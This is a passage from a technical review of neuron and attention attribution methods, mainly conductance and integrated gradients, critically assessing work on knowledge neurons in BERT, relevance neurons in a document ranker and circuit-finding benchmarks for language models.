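The second part of Captum's BERT tutorial uses conductance to score attention matrices for the same question, "What is important to us?". In BERT's last layer, the raw attention weights are high at the separator and along the diagonal, where each token attends to itself, but the conductance scores are not high there. For the start of the answer, four of the twelve heads link "what" and "it", one links "important" and "to", and one links "to" and "what". For the end of the answer, one head links "humans" and "kinds".

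The tutorial's commentary lists two heads that link "it" with "it". The text contains only one "it", so these scores lie on the diagonal, although the commentary describes the scores as free of diagonal patterns.

Conductance and self-attention attribution, the method of Hao and colleagues, can give the same attention weight very different scores. Suppose a weight is 0.2 on the padding baseline and 0.8 on the real text, while the quantity it multiplies goes from 0 to 1. The output is their product, so it rises from 0 to 0.8. If both change at a constant rate, conductance gives the weight $\int_0^1 0.6\,\alpha\, d\alpha = 0.3$ and the other factor 0.5. Self-attention attribution scales the weight up from zero with the other factor fixed at 1, which gives the weight the full 0.8. The scores differ because conductance measures the effect of the *change* in attention from the baseline, while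 self-attention attribution measures everything that passes through the weight.

This also affects how to read the low scores at the separator. Because Captum's baseline keeps the separators, the model may attend to them about as much on the baseline as on the real text. An attention weight that hardly changes along the path gets a low conductance even if the model relies on it. Hao and colleagues start the weights at zero, so a large weight with a low score must have had small slopes, or slopes that cancelled, which is better evidence that the model makes little use of the separator.

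To summarise all the heads in a layer, the tutorial takes the Euclidean norm of their scores for each pair of tokens. The norm ignores sign, so a pair that one head scores +1 and another −1 looks as important as a pair that both score +1. Adding the signed scores would give 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

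## What has neuron attribution found in language models?

A high attribution score shows that a neuron affected one output on one input. Researchers have often wanted to say what a neuron does in general, or even that it stores a particular fact, but that takes more evidence. A neuron that stored the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland would have to affect the answer however the question was worded, and have much less effect on answers to questions about other countries.

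### Sentiment filters in a convolutional network

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied conductance to a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The network is convolutional, not a transformer, and has 256 filters, 64 for each window length from three to six words. Each filter computes a value for every window in the text and passes on only the highest. A layer of ten neurons then combines the 256 values to classify the review.

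Across about 4,000 examples from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, almost every filter had conductance of only one sign. Each of these filters pushed the model's prediction either towards positive or towards negative.

The architecture may explain part of this division, because only two small layers follow the filters. If those layers were exactly linear, a filter's conductance would be a fixed weight times the change in its value, so its sign could change only if the value rose on some sentences and fell on others. There is less reason to expect such a clean split in a transformer, where a neuron's output passes through further attention and MLP blocks that can make the same activation support different words in different texts.

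To look for negation, they searched for filters whose conductance on the input "this is not good" was high and came mainly from the words "not good". This requires computing conductance separately for each word and filter, since a filter's total conductance doesn't show which words it came from. They found three such filters, then listed other sentences on which these had high conductance. Many contained a negation or a hedge ("if not memorable", "nothing if not sincere"), but one that called its subject "conceptually brilliant" had neither. The sentences for the "not bad" filters were more consistent, and included "it's never boring".

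Dhamdhere and colleagues' lists support the claim that the filters they identify often respond to negation. They also conclude that the network understands negation and has dedicated filters for it, but the lists don't show how many negated sentences leave these filters inactive, or whether the network misjudges negated sentences without them.

They removed filters one at a time on 100 sentences and compared the change in output with each filter's score. The average correlation was 0.88 for conductance, 0.19 for plain activation and −0.43 for internal influence. Gradient times activation reached 0.99, but they discount this because a local slope closely predicts the effect of removing a single unit. On most inputs, the filters' many positive and negative contributions largely cancelled, so the output depended on the small difference between them.

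### Knowledge neurons in BERT

The best-known claim that neurons store facts comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored the 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP blocks at the position of the blank. The output to explain was the probability $P$ of the right word. With $h_n$ for the activation of neuron $n$ on the real sentence, the score is

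$$\mathrm{Attr}_n = h_n \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha h_n)}{\partial h_n}\, d\alpha$$

This is IG-activations with a zero baseline, the formula Arora and colleagues also use for their zero-baseline runs. Like layer IG, it moves a hidden state along a straight line.

Dai and colleagues almost certainly computed layer IG on the MLP activation at the blank, moving each layer's neurons together. Their formula as written moves one neuron at a time, which would give the same scores as setting each neuron to zero in turn, but the reported running time rules this out. They used 20 steps and nine sentences per fact, and each fact took 13.3 seconds. Moving 36,864 neurons separately would have required about 6.6 million passes in that time, while moving each layer's neurons together requires 2,160.

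Dai and colleagues compared paraphrases of each fact because a single sentence can't separate neurons that serve the fact from neurons that serve its wording. The dataset they used, ParaRel, has 27,738 facts of 34 kinds ("relations"), with almost nine sentence patterns per relation on average. For each sentence, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. Of these, they kept only neurons shared by more than 70% of a fact's sentences, adjusting that threshold for each relation until facts had between two and five neurons on average. The small number of neurons per fact is therefore partly set by the method.

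They compared these neurons with the ones that the same procedure selects when it ranks by activation alone:

| | IG scores | Activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right word's probability, neurons set to 0 | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the right word's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

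The percentages are relative, so a 29% drop would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method selects neurons for roughly the effect the test measures. If a neuron scores high against a zero baseline, setting its activation to zero should lower the probability. Doubling the activation is a fairer test because it goes beyond the range the scores cover.

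The neurons also responded to text from outside the dataset. Their average activation was 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both the subject and object of a fact, compared with 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject and −0.018 on random texts. For Dublin, the texts that activated the neurons most called it Ireland's capital, while a text that called it an iconic destination in Ireland activated them much less. This is the study's best evidence that the neurons respond to a relation and not just to a pair of names.

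Dai and colleagues also tried to edit facts. They changed the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, subtracting the word embedding of the old answer and adding eight times that of the new one. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became its top prediction in 34.4%, compared with 4.7% and 0% for random neurons. But adding a word's embedding to the output vector of any neuron that fires on the sentence will raise that word's score, whether or not the neuron held the old fact, and a random neuron may not fire there at all. Neurons that fire equally strongly would have been a better control.

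Erasing a whole relation had a similarly ambiguous result. Zeroing the output vectors of 20 neurons for "place of birth" raised BERT's perplexity on that relation from 1,450 to 2,996, and on other relations by 1.1%. Perplexity is roughly one divided by the typical probability of the right word, so the starting value of 1,450 means that BERT hardly knew these birthplaces before the erasure.

### Do the neurons hold the fact or push the word?

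The filter removes neurons that respond to one wording of a fact. But all paraphrases have the same answer, so it keeps a neuron that simply makes the word "Dublin" more likely in suitable contexts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same rule and filter to grammar, where the answer is not a fact about the world. In sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses", BERT had to prefer "those" to "that".

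One neuron in layer 9 appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another in layer 10 appeared for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". Setting the layer 9 neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but more often goes with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns", which are statistical regularities in which words go together.

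Their result weakens the inference from the scores to stored facts, because the rule finds equally compact sets of neurons, at similar depths, for a pattern of word use. It doesn't refute the claim that BERT keeps facts in a few neurons, since a defender could say that BERT stores grammar there as well.

Changing a few neurons can shift a probability by a third, but Niu and colleagues also point out that such effects seldom change an answer. Suppressing the grammar neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons in two other models produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases.

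They applied a stricter test to ROME, an editing method that does not use IG to choose its target. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". If the edit had changed a stored fact, both completions should have changed.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether paraphrases lead to the same neurons. For each fact, they measured consistency as the share of all the neurons found that appeared for more than one wording. If three wordings give the sets {a, b}, {a, c} and {d}, only a recurs among the four neurons, so the consistency is 0.25.

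Consistency was low, and lowest in the largest model tested. The share of facts that all three localisation methods, including that of Dai and colleagues, classed as inconsistent was 42% in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. These shares depend on the threshold for inconsistency, but even the facts classed as consistent in Llama 3 had an average consistency score of only 0.16 under Dai and colleagues' method.

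Erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact had little effect on its other wordings. In Llama 3, the effect on paraphrases, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for inconsistent facts and 0.30 for consistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all wordings at once raised the effect for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues defend a revised version of the knowledge neuron idea. They propose that neurons belong to a query, meaning one way of asking for a fact, and that attention selects the right neurons for each query. On Llama 3, an editing method built on this idea erased facts 8–9% better than two alternatives. Their account is consistent with much of the original evidence, because a neuron can still matter for a given question, but they drop the idea that a fact has a fixed place in the model.

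Other studies have found that separate sets of neurons can each express the same fact. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024), which looks for neurons used for the same fact in several languages, cites work on these "degenerate" knowledge neurons. Removing one set may then have little effect, even though its neurons normally contribute.

### What newer studies add

Much recent work uses the rule as a tool without testing it. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) uses it to separate neurons that help with a task from neurons that hurt. It applies the rule to the summed log probability of a whole answer, so answers can have several tokens. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) also extends IG to neurons, to remove harmful ones, and *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find and strengthen neurons for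 knowledge about social bias. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) sorts high-scoring neurons in Llama 3 by the part of speech of the next word. It keeps the top 5% in each layer, which is hundreds of neurons, compared with two to five in the original study.

Any flaw in the rule also affects work that relies on it. For example, *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses the activity of knowledge neurons to measure whether a model recalls a fact while reasoning. This measure assumes that a fact's neurons stay the same across contexts, but Chen and colleagues found that this is false for most facts in Llama 3.

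In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the method of Dai and colleagues to the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 on at least 16 prompts, even though the prompts had different answers, such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Balogh had already identified all eight among 27 neurons that adjust predictions in general, for example by favouring common words such as "the". He concludes that a high IG score shows that a neuron influences the answer, but not that it stores the fact.

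Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. If Balogh ranked neurons by the size of their scores regardless of sign, the list would include neurons that lower that probability, so a rise would be expected. If he ranked only by positive scores, the scores were wrong about the direction of the effect. Either way, a neuron on this list is a poor candidate for storing the answer. The evidence comes from one layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether it carries over to BERT.

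A zero baseline can produce this pattern because it gives a neuron credit even for activation that is the same on every prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows a case in Qwen3-0.6B, where the model chose between two capitals labelled A and B. Yavuz selected 12 neurons by gradient times activation and by the measured effect of setting neurons to zero. He did not use IG, but the zero baseline is the same.

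Zeroing the 12 neurons cut the model's preference for the right letter by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The same neuron was the strongest on all 10 questions. But giving the neurons their values from other capital questions hardly changed the preference, so the signal the model relied on was not specific to Paris. The neurons' activations were nearly constant, typically differing from their averages by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53.

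This objection applies less to the original BERT neurons, because facts of different relations rarely shared them and they barely activated on random text. It applies fully to the neurons that Dai and colleagues picked by activation alone, whose activation averaged more than 2.2 on any kind of text.

Yavuz found more specific neurons for two-step questions. One such question leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. When Yavuz copied 12 activations into it from the one-step question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the model preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Across similar questions, the copied activations reversed the preference in 10 of 11 cases in both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in 8 of 10 in Gemma 3 1B. Copying the activations of random neurons never reversed it. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened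 the right answer considerably, so part of the effect comes from disruption rather than the transfer of "Simba".

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so every subset could be tested. In 17 of the 28 cases where the preference reversed, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone, so no single neuron was necessary. The whole group worked on rephrased versions of its own question but much less on other questions.

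In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues report small sets of neurons for steps in a similar task, which goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Steering these neurons changes the model's answer. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports an even more local result with a different method, which selects neurons that respond consistently to mentions of a particular person or thing. Suppressing one of these "entity cells" makes the model lose facts about that entity, and activating one is often enough to recover them. But such a neuron acts at the mention of the name, so it may only identify the entity, while other parts of the network supply the facts.

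Newer studies support the older finding that a handful of neurons can change an answer, and they extend it to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. However, they weaken the claim that the model stores the fact in those neurons. Neurons may also not be the best units for studying where facts are stored. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compares neurons located by a variant of IG with sparse-autoencoder features and argues for using the features.

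### Relevance neurons in a document ranker

In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that serve a task, a more modest goal than locating where a model stores a fact. They studied MonoBERT, a version of BERT that reads a search query and a passage together (a cross-encoder) and classifies the passage as relevant or not. A search engine can then rank passages by their probability of being relevant.

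They used Shrikumar and colleagues' form of conductance with 100 steps and summed each unit's scores over all tokens. They counted the outputs of every linear map in the network as "neurons", including attention queries, keys and values, so many of these neurons are coordinates in spaces with no privileged basis.

They compared baselines by experiment and chose one that replaces every token with padding. A neutral baseline should give the two labels equal probability, a difference of 0. On 1,000 real inputs, the average difference was 1. Replacing every token with padding reduced it to 0.21, while replacing every token with a zero vector reduced it only to 0.67. Replacing just the query left it at 1, so the model was as confident without a query as with one.

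Vast and colleagues scored the importance of neurons on eight datasets, covering areas such as web search, biomedicine and news. They calculated separate scores for passages that the model correctly judged relevant and passages that it correctly judged non-relevant. For each label, some neurons ranked among the most important on every dataset. The top neurons for the two labels hardly overlapped.

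Having only two labels helps explain this lack of overlap, because anything that raises the probability of one label lowers that of the other by the same amount. A neuron that always pushes towards "relevant" therefore scores high for that label and below zero for "non-relevant". To reach both lists, a neuron would have to push towards "relevant" on relevant passages and towards "non-relevant" on the rest. If the scores explain probabilities, the lack of overlap suggests that most top neurons push the same way whatever the passage.

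They also suggest that MonoBERT has separate neurons for domains outside its training data, which came from the web-search dataset MS MARCO. One of their arguments is that the other seven datasets share more top neurons than all eight do. But leaving out any dataset, not just MS MARCO, can only raise the number of shared neurons or keep it the same. Comparing datasets in pairs is fairer, and the pattern is clear in that comparison only after they leave out two datasets.

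To test the neurons, the researchers set them to zero and had the model rank each query's relevant passages among 20 others retrieved by a word-matching method. They scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages are closer to the top of the first ten results. The table gives the percentage drop in nDCG@10 on MS MARCO and the average drop across the five subject areas of another benchmark, LoTTE. A minus sign means that the ranking improved.

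| Neurons set to zero | MS MARCO, 0.1% of neurons | MS MARCO, 1% | LoTTE, 0.1% | LoTTE, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for "relevant" on MS MARCO | 4.87 | 8.94 | 3.32 | 8.97 |
| Top for "non-relevant" on MS MARCO | 42.92 | 52.09 | 35.55 | 48.40 |
| "Relevant" neurons common to all datasets | 0.45 | 3.69 | −0.01 | −0.31 |
| "Non-relevant" neurons common to all datasets | 2.44 | 12.24 | 3.25 | 8.71 |
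| Random neurons in the same layers | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.53 | −0.93 |

Only the second row shows statistically significant drops, on MS MARCO and all five LoTTE areas. At 1%, the method removes roughly 2,000 neurons, a large group by the standards of knowledge neurons. Removing 2,000 random neurons barely affects the ranking, which is good evidence that conductance found neurons that MonoBERT needs.

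The "relevant" neurons may matter less because ranking depends only on the order of the passages. A neuron that raises the relevance of every passage equally can have a high conductance, but removing it leaves the order unchanged. Neurons that lower unsuitable passages in the ranking would matter more, since each relevant passage competes with 20 others that already match the query's words.

The neurons common to all datasets are the best candidates for a general relevance mechanism, but removing them does little damage. These sets are also smaller, because a neuron has to make every dataset's list, so comparing them with the full lists is uneven. The experiment firmly supports the claim that the top "non-relevant" neurons on MS MARCO matter. It supports much more weakly the conclusion of Vast and colleagues that two independent sets of neurons decide relevance on any dataset.

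The removal test also differs from conductance because setting a neuron to zero removes even the activation it already had on padding, which conductance doesn't count. Setting each neuron to its value on the padded input instead would match conductance more closely.

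## Do the highest-scoring units matter when they are removed?

If a score measures how much a unit contributes to an output, removing high-scoring units should change the output more than removing others. The first papers on conductance tested this. The results depend on whether researchers remove one unit or many, because the remaining units can compensate for a removed one.

### One filter at a time

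Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier, with 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For each photograph, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched them off one by one, and recorded how far the score of the predicted label fell. They did the same with the top ten filters chosen by each of three other methods.

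| Method | Correlation with the effect of removing one filter |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

As with their review classifier, they discount the lead of gradient times activation, because this test artificially favours it. Removing one filter out of thousands usually changes the later layers only a little, so the network responds almost linearly:

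$$F(h) - F(h \text{ with } h_j = 0) \approx h_j\,\frac{\partial F(h)}{\partial h_j}$$

The right-hand side is gradient times activation. Conductance averages slopes along the path from a black image to the photograph. The other filters usually respond less on the darker images along that path too, so those slopes are measured under different conditions from a photograph with one filter missing. As in the document ranker, setting a filter to zero can also remove activation it already has on the baseline.

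The four correlations are also not strictly comparable, because Dhamdhere and colleagues apparently judged each method on its own top ten filters.

Removing units in groups instead of one at a time can reverse the ranking of gradient times activation and conductance. Suppose two units both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and the output is $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$. The output is capped at the real input, so gradient times activation gives both units 0, while conductance gives each 1/2. Removing one unit leaves the output at 1, as gradient times activation predicts. Removing both lowers the output by 1, the sum of the two conductance scores.

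When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed the filters with the highest conductance, removing an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters was enough to change the predicted label. Only 3 of the 100 photographs needed more than 10 removals, and none needed more than 16. By contrast, removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed only 5 of the 100 predictions. The paper doesn't report this test for gradient times activation, which came closer to matching conductance than internal influence did.

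They did compare all four methods on another task, which involves no removal. For four sets of five labels, such as five kinds of water vessel, they trained classifiers on only the filters that each method ranked highest. With 5 filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the averages were 88% and 84%. Guessing would give 20%. The test sets had only about 20 images per label, but conductance had the highest average accuracy at every number of filters.

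### A group of neurons at once

Shrikumar and colleagues changed the removal test in two ways that suit conductance better. They removed 10% of a layer's neurons together, and they set each neuron to its value on the black baseline image instead of zero. They chose the neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline, so every method was tested on the same removal. Each method's prediction was the sum of its scores for the removed neurons, and the error was how far that sum was from the actual change in output.

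The network was the digit classifier on which they timed the methods. The table shows the mean error in its two convolutional layers:

| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |

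Conductance was no better than a single gradient, and using ten times as many steps didn't help, so numerical error wasn't the problem. Completeness means that the scores of a whole layer add up to the effect of resetting the whole layer, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores of a tenth of the units add up to the effect of resetting only those units.

Conductance and gradient times difference probably come out nearly tied because of the kind of network tested. If a network uses only ReLU and has no bias terms, doubling the input doubles every activation and leaves every slope unchanged. The slopes are then constant along the path from a black image, and conductance equals gradient times difference exactly. A digit classifier with small bias terms would come close to this. Transformers would not, because attention and normalisation break the proportionality. Shrikumar and colleagues warn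 against generalising from the tie and advise against gradient times difference in general, because it misses saturated units.

### A common benchmark for language models

*MIB* (2025), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares attribution methods on the same language models and tasks. The benchmark tests only how a method ranks a model's parts, not whether the scores predict the size of an effect.

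The parts are either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or the edges between them. An edge is what one component contributes to the input of one later component. Each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can replace one term of the sum for one later component and leave it unchanged for all the others.

The test keeps the top-ranked fraction $k$ of the parts as a circuit and gives all other parts their values on a counterfactual input, which calls for a different answer. It then measures faithfulness $f(k)$, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that survives, at sizes from 0.1% to 100%. Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

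$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A CMD of 0 means that circuits of every size reproduce the full model's preference.

A random order gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. Random circuits keep almost none of the preference until they contain most of the model, and the two largest sizes tested are 50% and 100%, so the measured curve stays near 0 up to 50% and then rises in a straight line to 1. The triangle under that line has an area of 0.25.

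*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, suggests CPR for finding parts that help the model do a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including behaviour that hurts its performance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues, however, that CMD can give a method a worse score for correctly identifying harmful parts.

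Suppose a model's preference of 4 is the sum of independent contributions from ten components, where one contributes −5 and the other nine contribute +1 each. A method that ranks components by the size of their effect correctly puts the −5 first, so its one-component circuit has a faithfulness of −1.25. Over circuits of one to ten components, its average distance from 1 is 1.125. A method that wrongly puts this component last has an average distance of 0.525, so it gets the better score.

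### One gradient against many on Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues give CMD scores for Llama 3.1 on five tasks. One is indirect object identification (IOI), where a sentence mentions two people and the model has to complete it with the right name. The others are arithmetic, a multiple-choice task, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science questions.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Average |
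|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, single gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Edges, RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Edges, IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Edges, IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Components, IG-inputs | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Components, single gradient | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
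| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Edge attribution patching, the single-gradient method, applies gradient times difference to an edge. It multiplies the change in one component's output between the two inputs by the gradient at the input of a later component. IG-inputs and IG-activations use several gradients for each edge.

All four edge methods beat a random order by a wide margin, but integrating along a path didn't help. Hanna and colleagues introduced IG-inputs to approximate the effect of removing an edge more accurately than one gradient does. It takes more computation and scores slightly worse on these tasks. IOI and arithmetic are too easy to show differences between the methods, so the comparison rests on three other tasks. Most of the gap between IG-activations and the rest comes from the two ARC sets.

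One possible reason IG-activations does worse than IG-inputs is that the benchmark replaces most of the model at once. IG-inputs also changes the whole model as it blends the inputs, whereas IG-activations blends one component and leaves the others at their real values. This can't be the whole explanation, because the single gradient leaves everything at its real value and does better than both.

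Ranking whole components works much less well than ranking edges. The benchmark measures a circuit's size in edges, as the shared-task report explains, and including a component counts as including every edge that leaves it. If a method that ranks components needs only one of those edges, the others still add to the circuit's size.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, tries to get the benefits of integration from one backward pass. Jafari and colleagues published it in 2025, and Arora and colleagues say that they developed it concurrently. It runs the model normally but changes how gradients flow back through it, with three quantities frozen at their values on the real input:

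- the attention weights
- the number by which each normalisation step divides
- the multiplier inside the MLP's nonlinear function SiLU, which computes $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, so that $\sigma(x)$ counts as a constant

What remains is linear except for the MLP blocks, where Llama multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If the input to such a block doubles, its output quadruples. For any function $f$ that grows with the square of its input in this way, a theorem of Euler gives

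$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 2 f(x)$$

so gradient times input counts the output twice. RelP halves the gradient wherever two such vectors multiply, which makes the scores add up again. If the output is $h_1 h_2$ and both units go from 0 to 1, RelP gives each unit 1/2, the same as layer IG.

The proof in the paper multiplies gradients by activations, so it covers only a zero baseline. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ both go from 1 to 2, their product rises by 3. RelP multiplies each unit's change of 1 by half the final slope of 2, so the two scores total 2. Layer IG gives each unit 1.5, which adds up to the full 3. Arora and colleagues' main experiment used differences between paired sentences, so its RelP scores need not add up to the change in output.

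RelP nevertheless worked better than IG in that experiment, which tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. With MLP activations, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them destroyed almost all of it. RelP needed one backward pass per example, while IG-activations used ten. RelP also beat IG on MLP outputs and the residual stream, but not on sparse-autoencoder features of the residual stream. Its advantage on MLP activations held with a zero baseline, which does not use a paired sentence for scoring.

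The researchers also scored the connections between the top 1,000 neurons. Keeping about 100,000 connections preserved over 80% of the preference when they chose the connections with RelP, and less when they used IG. This version of RelP blocked gradients through the MLP blocks between two neurons, so it measured only the direct effect of one neuron on the other.

They also used RelP on the city-to-capital questions from the previous section. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", it found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. They multiplied each group's activations by factors from −4 to 4 and chose one factor per group. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state. In a separate test on 50 questions, multiplying a single neuron's activation by factors between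 0 and 2 could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of them. These results show that the neurons can affect the answer, but not that the model fails without them.

### Which IG variants agree?

*Matryoshka Attribution* reports that IG-inputs and conductance, two ways of applying IG inside a model, "strongly agree" on the benchmark. The two would be equal if every activation changed at a constant rate along the path, so the paper takes their agreement as a sign that the real rates don't vary much.

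The table shows the paper's CPR scores for ranking whole components, averaged over 12 combinations of model and task. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Higher CPR is better, so these scores can't be compared with the CMD scores above.

| Method | Average CPR |
|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 0.46 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| IG-inputs, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| Conductance, 5 steps | 0.83 |
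| IG-inputs, 30 steps | 1.29 |
| IG-inputs, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Learned mask | 2.06 |

IG-inputs and conductance have almost equal average scores, but their scores differ more on individual tasks. With Llama, IG-inputs scores 0.39 and conductance 0.62 on IOI, while IG-inputs scores 0.48 and conductance 0.26 on addition. Some of the agreement comes from both methods failing, as on IOI with Qwen, where both score 0.25, no better than a random order.

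The number of steps mattered far more than the choice between these variants. Raising it from 5 to 10 lifted the IG-inputs score on that Qwen task from 0.25 to 1.37, and the overall average from 0.82 to 1.30. Using 30 steps gave no further improvement. These results fit Arora and colleagues' claim that IG is noisy in deep models and takes a lot of compute to calculate accurately, for which they cite a 2024 study by Makino and colleagues on the number of integration steps.

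When the goal is one ranking for a whole dataset, expected gradients gets the same accuracy with less compute. It takes one random point on the path for each example instead of several fixed points, and the errors average out over the examples. It scores 1.31 with a single backward pass per example.

The agreement between IG-inputs and conductance does not extend to layer IG. *Matryoshka Attribution* leaves both layer IG and IG-activations out of this comparison, and IG-activations did worse than IG-inputs on Llama's edges. The result also doesn't show that IG-inputs and conductance agree on single neurons. A head or an MLP block sums many coordinates, which can smooth out uneven changes, whereas one neuron may switch on halfway along the path and off again before the end.

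RelP trails ten-step IG here, although it did better on agreement and on Llama's edges. This is probably because RelP freezes attention weights, so a component that works by changing where a later head attends gets no attribution for that effect. AttnLRP, another method that changes the backward pass, uses similar rules but lets gradients flow through the attention weights, and it matches ten-step IG with one pass. Unfreezing attention in RelP raised its score on IOI with GPT-2 from 0.25 to 1.41. The same change lowered its score on IOI with Llama from 1.11 to 0.41, so the attention rule can't explain every difference.

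### Measuring every removal, or learning the order

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, ten-step IG ranks components better than replacing each one in turn with its counterfactual value and measuring the effect. Ten-step IG's scores average 1.30 over the 12 combinations, compared with about 1.15 for replacement. Replacement also takes 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task, while ten-step IG takes 1,000 to 10,000 backward passes.

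Exact removal effects can give a worse ranking because the benchmark replaces many components together. In the example with $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$, removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, so this method would rank both at the bottom, but removing both eliminates the whole output. The opposite test, which starts from the counterfactual run and restores one component at a time, scores only about 0.28 on average, close to a random order. If a task needs several components together, restoring only one of them has no effect.

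Learned masks avoid the problem by training on groups of components. The Matryoshka method gives every component an adjustable score. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size $k$, mostly keeps the $k$ highest-scoring components, with a soft boundary, and moves the others towards their counterfactual values. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to strengthen the model's preference for the right answer. Over many steps, this produces a single ranking that works at all circuit sizes.

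The learned mask scores 2.06 for components and 6.59 for edges. For edges, ten-step IG-inputs scores 1.61 and Edge Pruning, an earlier method that learns a mask, scores 2.53. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses secret test data, the edge version scores 5.6 and the next entry scores 1.95.

*Matryoshka Attribution* proves that when its scores are trained with plain gradient descent, the scores after the first step are on average a form of IG-inputs that gives the middle of the path the most weight, with a constant subtracted. Without learning, the method gets 1.33, about the same as ten-step IG. The rest of the gain comes from updating the scores while other components are partly removed.

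However, a CPR of 6.59 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' logit difference in favour of the right answer is more than six times the full model's. The mask's ranking leaves out parts of the model that reduce this difference. This is useful for finding which parts help on a task, but the resulting circuits behave very differently from the full model. The comparison also favours the mask because it is trained on the logit difference, which CPR measures.

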